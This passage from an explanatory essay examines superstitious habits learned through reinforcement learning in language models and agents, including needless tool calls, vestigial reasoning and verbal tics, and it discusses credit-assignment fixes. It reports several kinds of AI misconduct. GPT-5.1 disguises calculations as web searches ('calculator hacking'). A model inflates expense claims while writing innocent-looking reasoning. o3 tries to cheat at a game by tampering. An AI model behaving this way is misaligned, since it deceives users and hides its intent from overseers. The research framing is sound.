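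In the first version of their paper, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work. In their February 2026 revision, they explain the gains by clipping and write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also called *Spurious Rewards*, recommends testing new training methods on several families of models and comparing them with runs that use meaningless rewards. This advice holds whichever explanation is right, because without such a comparison a developer could credit a new reward for an improvement that random numbers would also have produced.

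### Reasoning left over from training

Useless habits might also appear in a model's chain of thought, as steps that have no effect on the answer. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a 2025 essay, proposes that training preserves patterns of reasoning because they once accompanied high reward. It compares them to vestigial organs, which evolution leaves in place after they stop being useful.

The essay's main example is a task from Andy Arditi and colleagues, in which a model approves or rejects loan applications and must learn a hidden rule from its rewards. If the rule is to approve Canadians, the model approves some of them by luck early in training, perhaps after writing about their income. The reward makes the model more likely to repeat the remarks about income as well as the approval. Meanwhile, the model may learn to connect "Canadian" directly with approval when it writes its decision,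 without mentioning nationality in its reasoning. After that, the reasoning no longer affects the reward.

GRPO would do little to remove the leftover text. Once the model nearly always makes the right decision, most groups contain only correct answers and provide no learning signal. An outcome reward also does not penalize extra length. Developers could subtract a small amount from the reward for each token, but this might also encourage the model to compress its reasoning into a form that people cannot read.

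Arditi tested the idea by making the trained model decide immediately, with no written reasoning. It mostly made the same decisions but was slightly less accurate. The essay attributes the drop to unfamiliarity, since the model never had to answer this way in training.

The reasoning also changed in ways that fit the theory. One hidden rule was to approve applicants with a positive net income, and another was to approve those with a negative one. A model that mentions income will usually favour the richer applicant, which is correct only under the first rule. Reward should therefore encourage mentions of income under the first rule and discourage them under the second, even though income determines the correct decision under both. Across several rules, Arditi and colleagues found that training made the model mention the deciding factor more often under some and less often under others.

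A reader of the essay described a similar informal experiment, in which a model filed expense claims. The model earned reward for getting more money but lost reward if its reasoning contained a plan to lie. It learned to inflate the claims while writing innocent reasoning, and kept inflating them when the reader deleted the reasoning. This is weaker evidence about outcome rewards, because the penalty applied to the reasoning.

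These tests show that a trained model doesn't need its reasoning for the task, but it may have needed it earlier in training. For example, reasoning about nationality might have helped at first, then become unnecessary once the model could decide without it. That would be an outdated habit, like the robot's trips to a disconnected charging station. It would be a superstition if the model kept remarking on income only because such remarks had happened to precede lucky approvals. Repeating Arditi's test on copies of the model saved early in training could help distinguish the two.

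The loan task is also simple enough for a network to solve in one step. A long calculation may not be, so removing the reasoning from a mathematics answer would probably reduce accuracy much more.

Strange text may also be useful. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that three models trained on outcome rewards, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often mixed random words and nonsensical phrases into their reasoning before giving a clear final answer. The models did worse when researchers removed the illegible parts, so some of that text may have been helping, even though it looks like an uncorrected accident of training. As with the loans, the models may have done worse partly because the situation was unfamiliar.

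### Whether reward becomes the goal

The essay on vestigial reasoning depends on a view of reward that Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, defended in 2022. In this view, reward is a number that the learning rule uses to change the network, and it strengthens the computations that led to it. The network may or may not also come to aim at reward. People often assume that an agent trained by reinforcement learning will try to get as much reward as possible, but Turner argued that this confuses the learning rule with the agent it produces.

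A person might train a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button that gives it reward when it does so. Training strengthens whatever made the robot notice rubbish and carry it to the bin. If the robot never presses the button itself during training, training doesn't strengthen a tendency to press it. Turner thinks that by the time the robot understands what the button does, it may already have other aims and no desire to press it.

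Turner described reward as strengthening the computations that produced it. Policy gradient rules also strengthen computations that were merely active at the time, which makes superstition possible. When someone asked him what would happen if the agent sometimes got the reward without doing the task, Turner replied that this would probably train other tendencies into the agent as well.

Critics did not deny that reward works by changing the network. One objected that a capable agent that chooses whatever it expects to be rewarded will usually get more reward than one that only tries to do the task, so training should favour the reward-seeking agent in the long run. Defenders of Turner's view answered that no agent tries everything, and an agent may never encounter the situations in which the two policies differ. The critic replied that limited exploration would preserve an aim such as finishing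 the task only if finishing it and being rewarded coincided almost perfectly throughout training.

The learning method matters too. Another critic imagined a small grid in which an agent does a simple task, then a machine elsewhere in the grid sets some buttons, and the pattern of the buttons determines the reward. In 99 per cent of episodes the pattern matches how well the agent did the task, and in the rest it is random. The critic expected a simple policy gradient agent to learn the task and ignore the buttons, at least if pressing them at random would usually lower the reward. The critic thought an agent that models its surroundings and plans ahead, or one designed to explore thoroughly, would be more likely to discover them. Turner said he would make similar predictions, so the two disagreed less about simple agents than about how far the argument extends to others.

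Some researchers thought the point was already familiar. One group said the same idea was central to its 2019 work on networks with their own objectives. Others suggested distinguishing what the learning rule optimises from what the trained policy pursues, because "the agent's goal" could mean either.

The random-reward experiments fit the part of Turner's argument that most of his critics accepted. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers had no effect on its reward, so there was nothing for it to pursue, yet training still changed how it wrote. These experiments cannot settle the disputed part, which is what a more capable model would pursue if its actions did affect the reward.

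## Needless tool calls and verbal habits in language models

Many language models can search the web or run Python code by writing a request, known as a tool call, between special markers. A program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Reinforcement learning treats the call as part of the answer, so a reward for a correct answer can strengthen every call in it, including calls that contributed nothing.

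### Tools for easy questions

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested whether 16 models needed tools to solve GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Each model first answered every question eight times without tools. A question counted as simple for that model if at least half of its answers were correct. The researchers then let the models decide whether to use tools. On simple questions, the models averaged 0.93 calls per question, only slightly fewer than on the harder ones.

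Most models did worse on the simple questions when they had tools. Average accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points in the leading models, by 3 points in models trained with reinforcement learning to use tools, and by 14 points in other open models. Part of this fall may come from how the researchers sorted the questions. A model that got a question right by luck in the first round would tend to do worse on it in the second, with or without tools. But Zeng and colleagues also ran a test with 1,024 attempts per question, which greatly reduces the effect of luck. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, still made about 2.2 tool calls per question on problems it solved more than 90 per cent of the time without tools, and having tools tended to lower its accuracy on them.

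Zeng and colleagues offer two explanations for needless tool calls. The first is that models underestimate what they know. The second is that outcome rewards encourage needless calls, because a correct answer earns the same reward however many calls the model makes. When they trained models with a reward that also depended on the number of calls, tool use fell by 66.7 per cent in a model with 7 billion parameters and by 60.7 per cent in one with 32 billion, with no loss of accuracy. To test the first explanation, they trained models to prefer correct answers with few calls, which cut tool use by 82.8 per cent in the larger model. Both methods directly favour fewer calls, so the results show that many calls were unnecessary but are weaker evidence of what caused them.

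The lack of a penalty explains why needless calls survive, but not why they become more common. If a model answers an easy question correctly every time, all its answers get the same reward and GRPO changes nothing. The increase probably comes from harder questions, on which the models trained to use tools were about 11 points more accurate with tools than without. Training on these questions could make models call tools more often in general, including on questions that don't need them. Many needless calls would then be a useful habit applied too widely, and only calls that became more common because they happened to accompany correct answers would be superstitious.

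### An irrelevant label that triggers a search

A model can also learn to call a tool in response to a detail that is irrelevant to whether the tool is needed. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created this problem deliberately. They trained a model on 500 factual questions, for which a web search is often useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which Python is more useful. In each training run, they added the same irrelevant text, or cue, to every question of one kind but not the other.

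Three of the cues had some association with searching. One was a made-up source label, WEB_INDEX_742, and another was the tag REFERENCE. The third was an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags and then stop, a format common in systems that look up documents. Three other cues were associated with programming: a Python notebook cell header, the first line of a Python script, and the tag CODE.

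The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also from Alibaba. Yang and colleagues trained it with GRPO, using eight answers per question and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Training lasted only 30 steps, with 64 questions each, so the model saw each question about twice.

They then gave the trained model each test question in two versions, one with the cue and one without. Their measure of the cue's effect is

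ΔTool = P(tool call | question with cue) − P(tool call | question without cue)

If the model searches on 30 per cent of questions with the cue and 5 per cent of the same questions without it, ΔTool is 25 percentage points. ΔTool is calculated like contingency, but it measures the effect of a cue on an action instead of the effect of an action on reward. Because the researchers chose which version contained the cue and kept the questions otherwise identical, a large difference is good evidence that the cue caused the extra calls. The calls are needless only if the tool gives no advantage on those questions.

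The table shows how often the model searched the web while solving mathematics problems, after training in which only factual questions carried the cue. The training problems came from DeepMath, and this training did not include GSM8K.

| Cue | DeepMath: with and without cue | Change | GSM8K: with and without cue | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source label | 22.6%, 2.7% | +19.9 | 40.1%, 0.9% | +39.2 |
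| REFERENCE tag | 9.5%, 1.8% | +7.7 | 21.3%, 1.2% | +20.1 |
| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4%, 1.7% | +21.7 | 9.5%, 0.0% | +9.5 |

Before training, the cues changed the search rate by at most 0.4 points. After training on the same questions without any cue, the largest increase was 1.8 points. The model therefore learned nearly all of this behaviour from questions that carried the cue.

GRPO is a plausible explanation. When the model wrote eight answers to a factual question, those that used a search were more likely to be correct, so the update made searching more likely after similar text. Every factual question had a source label and no mathematics problem did, so the training data could not show whether the question or the label mattered. There was a similar problem in the training data for the robot that always spun when it pressed the button.

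Yang and colleagues also varied the percentage of training questions with the answer-tag instruction that were factual. At 100 per cent, this cue raised searching on DeepMath by 21.7 points. The increase was 11.7 points at 80 per cent, zero at 70 per cent and 2.1 points at 50 per cent. The sharp drop between 80 and 70 per cent suggests a threshold, although each figure comes from a single training run with one cue.

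At 80 per cent, the model must have seen the cue on some mathematics problems during training, yet it kept the habit. An outcome reward did little to discourage the habit, because a needless search did not lower the reward if the answer was still correct.

### Cues for a tool the model had not mastered

The programming cues produced no comparable habit. After training in which the notebook header accompanied every mathematics problem, adding it to factual questions reduced Python use by 0.3 points. The CODE tag raised Python use by 0.7 points on questions like those in training and by 3.8 points on a separate set. The first line of a Python script raised it by about 5 points on both sets, but the effect was similar in a model that had never seen the cue in training.

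Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the model learned each task. Over the 30 steps, its accuracy rose from about 45 to 75 per cent on factual questions but stayed between about 45 and 50 per cent on mathematics. Searching brought more reward, so training strengthened it, and the model came to associate the cue with searching. Using Python brought little improvement, so the model had less to associate with a cue. This suggests that a model may pick up more false associations as it gets better at using a tool.

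The programming cues might also have failed because of their wording. To test this, the researchers swapped the cues, attaching the programming cues to factual questions and the search cues to mathematics problems. The programming cues now accompanied a task the model learned well, but they raised searching on mathematics by at most 3.5 points. The search cues, now attached to the task it learned badly, still hardly increased its use of Python.

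A strong habit therefore appeared only when the model had learned to use the tool and the cue already suggested that tool. The model seems to have built on associations from its earlier training. Pigeons fed on a timer likewise repeated movements they already made, rather than arbitrary ones.

The model did not learn to use Python well in any condition, so the claim about mastery rests on comparing one tool that the model learned to use with one that it did not. A programming cue might produce needless Python calls in a model that had learned Python well, or searching might be unusually easy to trigger.

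### A large change in behaviour and a small change in score

On GSM8K, the source label raised the share of arithmetic problems on which the model searched the web from 0.9 to 40.1 per cent, but accuracy fell only from 84.4 to 83.0 per cent. A developer who looked only at the answers would have had little reason to suspect the extra searches.

By contrast, the answer-tag instruction raised searching on GSM8K by only 9.5 points, but accuracy fell by 11.8 points, from 93.4 to 81.6 per cent. The extra searches could not explain the whole fall even if each had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The instruction itself probably made some problems harder, since it also lowered accuracy on DeepMath by 3.6 points before any training. The fall in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the harm that needless searches do.

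The searches fail the test of replacing the action, because the model did at least as well on the same problems when it rarely searched. But most of them are examples of causal confusion, not superstition. The model learned to search from rewards on factual questions, where searching often did help, and then searched in the wrong situation because it relied on the wrong signal. The robot that watched a wall lamp to find out whether its charger had power made the same kind of mistake.

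The runs in which the cue sometimes accompanied mathematics problems could have involved real superstition. If the model searched on one of these problems and then solved it by its own calculation, the reward could strengthen searching on later mathematics problems even though the search had not helped. Yang and colleagues did not report how often the model was rewarded after such searches, so their effect cannot be separated from that of useful searches.

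### A penalty for each needless call

To remove the habit, Yang and colleagues added a second reward that judged the calls themselves. During training, another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, saw the question, the tool and what the model had typed into it. It then decided whether a competent model could have answered the question correctly without that tool. Each call it judged unnecessary cost half a point:

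total reward = task reward − 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls

A correct answer earns 1 with no unnecessary tool calls, 0.5 with one, and 0 with two. A wrong answer with no unnecessary calls also earns 0.

The penalty matters most when all the answers are correct. Suppose the model solves a problem in all eight attempts but makes one needless search in four of them. Under the outcome reward, every answer receives 1, so every advantage is zero and training does not discourage the searches. With the penalty, four answers receive 1 and four receive 0.5. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the answers without a search get an advantage of +1 and those with one get −1. Training therefore discourages the searches, even though they do not affect the answers.

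This worked in all three runs. With the cue present, the model searched on at most 0.2 per cent of DeepMath problems and 0.3 per cent of GSM8K problems. Its accuracy on GSM8K with the cue was about 92 per cent, compared with 82 to 86 per cent after training with the cue but no penalty. On DeepMath, its accuracy with the cue was 2 to 6 points higher than after training without the penalty.

These figures cover only mathematics, where the model had no need to search, so they do not show whether it kept searching on factual questions when a search was useful. A penalty of half a point is large enough to suppress useful calls if the judge makes mistakes. A search that raises the probability of a correct answer from 30 to 70 per cent adds 0.4 to the expected reward, which is less than the 0.5 the model loses if the judge wrongly considers the search unnecessary. The judge's standard also refers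 to a competent model, and a small model may need help with something that a better one could do alone.

The study used one small model, 1,000 questions, a few artificial cues and one training run for each condition. In ordinary training data, misleading cues would be less obvious and would rarely accompany one kind of question so reliably. Yang and colleagues call for larger tests with more natural training data.

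### A browser used as a calculator

After releasing GPT-5.1 Thinking in November 2025, OpenAI found that the model sometimes used its browser tool to do a calculation while behaving as though it had searched the web. The company named this "calculator hacking". According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), it was the most frequent of the misaligned behaviours the company tracked in that model.

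The call might have produced the right number, but it could mislead users into thinking the model had looked something up when it had only done arithmetic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists this as a deceptive behaviour called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The name suggests some connection with a requirement to cite sources, but OpenAI does not explain it there.

The habit also appeared in later models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report 11 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 and 35 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave an overall deception rate of 1.6 per cent for GPT-5.2 Thinking, significantly lower than for GPT-5.1. Even a large change in one habit that occurs in about 0.01 per cent of responses would barely affect an overall rate of that size.

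Williams and colleagues were testing a way to predict such behaviour before release. They took real conversations with an older model, removed its last response and had the new model write another. An automated audit of these responses would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. But for GPT-5.4 the method predicted only 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, about a twentieth of the true rate. The researchers attribute the underestimate mainly to differences between the test environment and the real one. A habit that involves a tool may depend on details of how the tool works, so a test with a poor imitation of the tool can miss it.

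In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the test with public conversations that volunteers held with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1 Thinking showed the habit at a rate similar to that in actual use. The conversations predate GPT-5.1, so the habit did not depend on earlier examples of it.

OpenAI describes calculator hacking as a form of reward hacking, and Sheahan and Carroll write that the model "learned to invoke search superficially as if it were a calculator". Both descriptions imply that the calls earned reward during training, although neither publication identifies what was rewarded. If the model was rewarded for using the browser, the calls caused the reward and so were not superstitious.

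Part of the behaviour could still have been superstitious. If the reward required only a browser call, presenting that call as a search did not affect the reward. The model might then have come to present calls this way more often because the presentation accompanied calls that earned reward. But if a grader also read the answer and preferred one that seemed to rest on a search, the presentation was part of the hack. To tell which explanation is right, someone would need to know how the reward worked or rerun it on altered answers.

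### Goblins outside the personality that earned them

OpenAI's models developed a verbal habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The company was not especially alarmed at first, but a larger increase after GPT-5.4 led it to investigate.

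The investigators found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy had instructions to be playful and not to take itself too seriously. It accounted for 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

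OpenAI then looked for a cause in the training data. Its coding agent, Codex, compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers that contained these words.

This could explain why the model mentioned goblins under the Nerdy instructions, but it also mentioned them without those instructions, when that reward did not apply. OpenAI tracked both rates during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion, although the rate without the instructions started much lower. The same network writes in every style, so an update that makes a word more likely in one style can make it more likely in others.

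The habit could also spread by imitation. Developers sometimes collect a model's own answers and train a model to reproduce them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. If some of those answers mention goblins, the model learns to mention them more often, and the next answers collected from it contain more of them. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found a similar habit with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were relevant.

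OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it still had the habit. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction.

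OpenAI's account allows for two causes. In one passage, the company writes that it unknowingly gave especially high rewards to metaphors with creatures. If so, mentioning goblins raised the score and was not a superstition under Nerdy. Elsewhere, the company describes a process in which playful writing earned the reward and some of the rewarded answers happened to contain a verbal tic. In that case, mentioning goblins could have been a superstition, because the reward for the surrounding playful writing would also have reinforced it.

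Comparing the answers cannot distinguish between these causes, because answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. A more direct test, which OpenAI does not report, would be to replace the goblin in an answer with an ordinary word, leave everything else unchanged and score the answer again. The score would fall if the goblin itself had raised it, and stay the same if something else that accompanied the goblin had.

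The goblins also spread to settings where the Nerdy reward did not apply. There they came from a tendency the model had learned under Nerdy and from the model copying its own answers, not from accidental rewards in those settings. The copying resembles Skinner's feedback loop because a common habit becomes more common, but it can continue without reward.

The two mistakes are almost opposites. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the model relied too much on a cue and searched whenever the cue appeared. The goblin habit depended too little on its cue, since it earned reward only under the Nerdy instructions but also appeared without them. Training on the final score alone does not teach a model which features of a situation should limit a habit.

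### Tools that can write, pay or delete

A needless mention of a goblin wastes a few words, and a needless web search usually wastes a little time and money. But a search can also do harm. An agent working on a patient's records might put the patient's name into a search engine. The results might also contain hidden instructions from an attacker. This is called prompt injection, and OpenAI includes it in its safety tests.

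A needless call can do more harm when the tool changes something. An agent learning to shop on a simulated website might submit the payment form twice in some early successes, with the site ignoring the second submission. If the reward depends only on whether the right item arrives, the agent could come to submit every form twice. The second submission would be a true superstition, because it did nothing to earn the rewards that strengthened it. On a real website, this habit could make the customer pay twice.

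Deletion could become a habit in the same way. An agent trained to program in temporary copies of a project might learn to clear out a folder before running its tests, even when this is unnecessary. The deletion does no harm in training because each copy is discarded when the task ends, but on a user's computer it could erase the only copy of a week's work.

Even if needless deletions were as rare as GPT-5.4's calculator habit, a service producing a million responses a day would make about 350 of them daily. As with the robot and the heater, testing might not reveal them.

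Testing a new agent on real systems is also dangerous. Williams and colleagues point out that the agent could leak sensitive information or make damaging changes. They therefore used another language model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools. When the simulator had access to past tool results and a copy of the relevant code, a model trying to pick out the real session did no better than chance. Developers can use this method to check whether an agent deletes files needlessly, without losing any real ones.

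OpenAI also tests whether its models avoid accidentally destroying data. It trained GPT-5.4 Thinking to undo its own changes while preserving the user's work, and to follow rules about asking for confirmation before high-risk actions on a computer. A confirmation request lets the user stop a needless payment, but asking can become a needless habit too. Williams and colleagues recorded unnecessary requests for confirmation or clarification in 45 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.2 and about 18 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4. If an agent asks too often, people may start to approve its requests without reading them.

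Penalising every call that seems unnecessary could also discourage useful precautions. Yang and colleagues told their judge to count double-checking as unnecessary, which is reasonable for an arithmetic problem. But for an agent that makes payments, checking the account number twice may be very useful. If errors are rare, a short test without the second check will probably reveal no problems, and the developers might wrongly conclude that the check was a superstition.

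None of these studies traces any real damage to a superstitious action. Calculator hacking could mislead users, but OpenAI attributes it to reward hacking, and the double payment and the deleted folder are hypothetical. Superstition would be hard to prove as the cause of an accident. Investigators might learn from a log that an agent deleted a folder for no good reason, but a misunderstanding, a useful habit applied in the wrong place or a reward hack could have produced the same log. To establish superstition, they would also need training records showing that rewards had strengthened the deletion without depending on it.

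## How superstition is tested for and trained away

Developers can experiment on the agent even without training records. The simplest experiments interfere with a trained agent while it runs. Others retrain it, which takes more compute.

### Blocking the action or tossing a coin

The easiest test is to replace the suspect action with another and see whether the reward falls, as was done with the spinning robot.

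The result of blocking a behavior can depend on how long the block lasts. In the game Invest, blocking a single walk to the corner would not have stopped the payment. But if the agent was using the walk as a timer, it might later have failed to invest again and earned less. Developers therefore have to block the walk for whole games and count everything the agent earns.

A fall in reward is ambiguous too. The agent may have needed the action as a memory or a timer, as two of Blough's pigeons needed their movements, or the interruption may have put it in a situation it never met in training and couldn't handle. One control is to interrupt the agent just as often during an unrelated action. If the reward falls by the same amount, the interruption itself probably caused the drop. To check for a timer, developers can let the trained agent learn to use an on-screen countdown and then block the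 walk again. If the reward no longer falls, the agent was probably using the walk to keep time.

A complete block compares runs made under different rules, and other things may have changed between them. It is better to toss a coin at each opportunity to decide whether the agent takes the action. This also corrects the misleading contingency of 1 for the robot that spun only when its timer was due. If a coin decides whether it spins at the tenth step, the charge arrives either way, so the contingency drops to 0.

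Coin-toss tests need many trials. If the agent normally gets a charge half the time, developers need nearly 400 trials with the action and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points. To detect a difference of one point, they need nearly 40,000 of each. A short test that finds no difference may have missed a small benefit.

An average can also hide opposite effects, for example if spinning helps the robot on carpet but hinders it on tiles. Tossing the coin at every step disrupts any action that works only as part of a sequence. A pigeon that waves its head to remember a flickering light would lose the memory if the tosses kept interrupting the waving. Tossing once per episode avoids this.

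### Giving the reward anyway

Another test leaves the agent free to act but delivers rewards when it has not taken the suspect action. The agent must still be learning, because one with a fixed policy cannot respond to the change. If the habit fades, it was sensitive to whether reward depended on the action.

If the habit persists, we learn little from the test about how it began. Neuringer's pigeons kept pecking when food came whether or not they pecked, even though their first pecks really had produced grain. A greedy robot would keep spinning too.

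A harsher test withholds the reward whenever the agent takes the action, as Timberlake and Lucas did with pigeons that stood near the feeder. An agent that keeps taking the action even though it loses the reward each time probably has some other reason to do so, or has stopped exploring. If the agent stops, reward can control the habit, but an accidental reward did not necessarily create it.

### Training the agent again

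If early luck determined the habit, agents trained from different random seeds should develop different habits. With four equally likely ways to fidget while waiting, five agents would have only a 1 in 256 chance of all settling on the same one. When every run produces the same habit, the cause is more likely the task, the learning rule or the network the agents started from.

A habit that appears across training runs can still be useless. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reliably wrote more code when trained on random rewards with clipping, apparently because it already wrote a lot of code before that training. Changing the seed does not remove such a tendency, since developers usually start every run from the same pretrained model.

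Agents can learn different habits without being superstitious. In a maze with two equally short routes, half the agents may learn one route and half the other, although each agent needs its route to reach the goal. To test for superstition, developers would also have to block the habit in each agent.

Retraining a large model several times takes a lot of compute. Developers can use less by saving copies during training, finding the last copy without the habit, and restarting from it with different random seeds. If only some of the restarts develop the habit, chance played a part. If all of them do, the cause may predate that copy, so the developers would have to try an earlier one.

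### Resampling from before and after an action

With a language model, developers can restart a single run instead of the whole training process, because the record of the run is text that they can feed back to the model. Gerson and Aditya used this method in a short research project on commercial models whose internal workings they could not inspect. They measured the effect of an action as

effect = average outcome when resuming after the action − average outcome when resuming before it

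In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 played a version of noughts and crosses on a six-by-six board against a strong opponent. It earned 10 points for a win and lost 1 for a draw or a defeat. It could buy hints with points, or cheat by tampering with the game. The researchers measured how often it chose a hint over cheating. They took four of its runs and, for each action, resumed the run 20 times from just before the action and 20 times from just after.

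In one of these runs, the most influential action was an attempt to read the opponent's source code. It returned only an error message, so o3 learned nothing about how the opponent played. Yet o3 cheated more often when it resumed from a point after the attempt than from a point before it. GPT-5 did not show this effect. Gerson and Aditya could not explain the finding, but one possibility is that the failed attempt remained in the text that o3 read before each later decision. An action that fails at its apparent purpose can still change what the agent does next, much like a movement that serves as memory.

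Twenty runs on each side give only a rough estimate. If the outcome occurs in about half the runs, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 16 percentage points, and the largest of several differences tends to exaggerate the true effect. The other three runs showed the same pattern, which makes a fluke less likely.

Strong habits cause a further problem, because a model that resumes before an action may simply take it again. If it does so with probability p, the measured effect is

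(1 − p) × true effect

Resuming a run from just before an action understates the action's effect if the model usually repeats it. If the action lowers the success rate by 40 points and the model repeats it in 90 per cent of the resumed runs, the measured fall is only 4 points. To measure the full effect, developers have to make the model do something else at that point.

### Paying the reward at the step that earned it

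A better learning rule would give less credit to useless actions in the first place. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, proposed moving a delayed reward back to the steps that made it likely. They trained a second network to read an episode from the beginning and predict its total reward after every step. The reward for each step is then

new reward = prediction after the step − prediction before it

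The robot's charge arrives only if it pressed a button three steps earlier. Once the network has learned the task, its prediction starts at 0, rises to 1 when the robot presses the button, and stays at 1 while the robot rolls forward, reverses and spins. The press therefore receives the whole reward immediately, and the other moves receive nothing. This works even without a lamp to show that the robot has pressed the button, because the network can carry information forward through a sequence.

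The method adds any difference between the predicted and actual reward as a correction at the end of each episode, so the episode's total reward does not change. The best policy therefore stays the same even if the network divides the reward badly. But learning may still go wrong. If most early episodes with a charge also happened to include a spin, the prediction might rise by 0.1 at each spin. A robot that learns only from the immediate reward would then credit the spin with 0.1 and ignore the correction. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that their method may introduce "disturbing spurious reward signals".

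The researchers tested the new method on a task in which only the first two of 20 moves affected the reward, and on two other artificial tasks with long delays. It learned much faster than eligibility traces, and its advantage grew with the delay. Results on 52 Atari games were less decisive. PPO with the new method learned faster than PPO alone on 32 games and more slowly on 20, and finished with higher scores on 29 and lower scores on 23. If a coin toss decided each game, the split would be at least as uneven as 29 to 23 about half the time. The improvement was clearer in four games, including Bowling, that the researchers had selected for their delayed rewards.

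Dividing the reward among steps does not by itself prevent superstition. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a later method, IRCR, that gives every step an equal share. The robot's spin would then get the same credit as the button press, much as it does under REINFORCE.

### How much likelier was the action, given the outcome?

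Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, turned the usual question round. Instead of asking what reward tends to follow an action, their method asks how much more likely the action was in episodes that led to a particular outcome. Leaving out discounting, the credit an action receives for a later reward is

credit = (h / π − 1) × reward

Here π is the probability that the agent takes the action in that state, and h is the same probability given the outcome. By Bayes' rule, h/π equals the probability of the outcome after this action divided by the outcome's overall probability from that state.

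Suppose again that the robot presses its button in half of its episodes and, independently, spins in half. The table shows the credit for each action when a charge worth 1 arrives.

| Action | Usual probability (π) | Probability given a charge (h) | Ratio | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Spin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
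| Stand still | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

An inert action is equally common with and without the charge, so its ratio is 1 and its credit is zero. If h is exact, the credit is zero in every episode, whereas under REINFORCE it is zero only on average. The method can also update actions the robot did not take, so leaving the button alone loses credit when a charge arrives.

In practice, the agent has to estimate h from experience. If seven of the robot's first ten charges followed a spin, it might estimate h at 0.7 and give spinning a credit of 0.7/0.5 − 1 = 0.4. Chance alone would produce seven or more in about 17 per cent of such samples. Dividing by π also makes the credit sensitive to errors in h when an action is rare. If the robot spins only 1 per cent of the time, an error of 0.01 in h changes the credit by 1.

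Zero credit also doesn't remove an old habit. If a robot always spins, π and h both equal 1, so spinning gets zero credit and the robot learns neither to spin more nor to stop.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested two versions of the method on small problems, with 100 runs of each. In one problem, the agent's first choice determined whether it gained or lost a point at the end, and it received random rewards in between. The version based on future states handled this noise best. The version based on the total reward did about as well as an ordinary policy gradient, since it first had to learn how the noise behaved. In another problem, where the agent could not see which state it had reached, the future-state version failed but the total-reward version still helped. Harutyunyan and colleagues left larger problems to future work, and *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement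 Learning* (2021) was still examining how to learn h efficiently from limited data.

### Taking luck out of the reward

A baseline compares a reward with what the agent expected beforehand. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a baseline that also uses information that became known later. In their example, Alice joins a football game and plays badly, but her team wins because a team-mate, Megan, turns out to be excellent. An ordinary policy gradient would strengthen everything Alice did. Once the baseline accounts for Megan's skill, it predicts an almost certain win, so Alice's mistakes get almost no credit.

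The advantage becomes

advantage = reward − expected reward given the state and the later information

Later information used in the baseline must not depend on the action being credited. Suppose a caretaker switches on the robot's charger in half of the episodes. With an ordinary baseline of 0.5, a spin gets +0.5 credit when the charge arrives and −0.5 when it does not. If the robot learns afterwards whether the caretaker came, the baseline is 1 in the episodes when he came and 0 in the others, so a spin always gets zero credit.

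Usually nobody tells the agent which information is safe to use. Mesnard and colleagues therefore trained one network to extract information from the whole episode that helps predict the reward, and another to predict the agent's action from that information. They penalised the first network whenever its output helped the second predict the action.

If the information reveals the action, the method causes the opposite error from superstition. Suppose a video of the episode shows the robot pressing its button. A baseline that uses the video will predict the charge with certainty, so the press will get no credit. The agent then treats everything as luck, which Mesnard and colleagues compare to learned helplessness. In a simple test, their method did slightly worse when there was very little noise, because some information about the action had leaked through.

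They also used a game in which the agent could pick up a key, collect ten apples and then, if it had the key, open a door worth 1 point. The apples were worth either 1 or 10 points each, depending on the episode, so random variation in their value could swamp the reward for the key. An ordinary actor-critic needed about three billion steps to reach an 80 per cent chance of opening the door, whereas the new method learned to do so quickly and consistently. Hindsight credit did worse than the new method. It also struggled when every apple was worth 1 point, a version the ordinary actor-critic solved. Mesnard and colleagues suggest that errors in the learned value of h could explain this.

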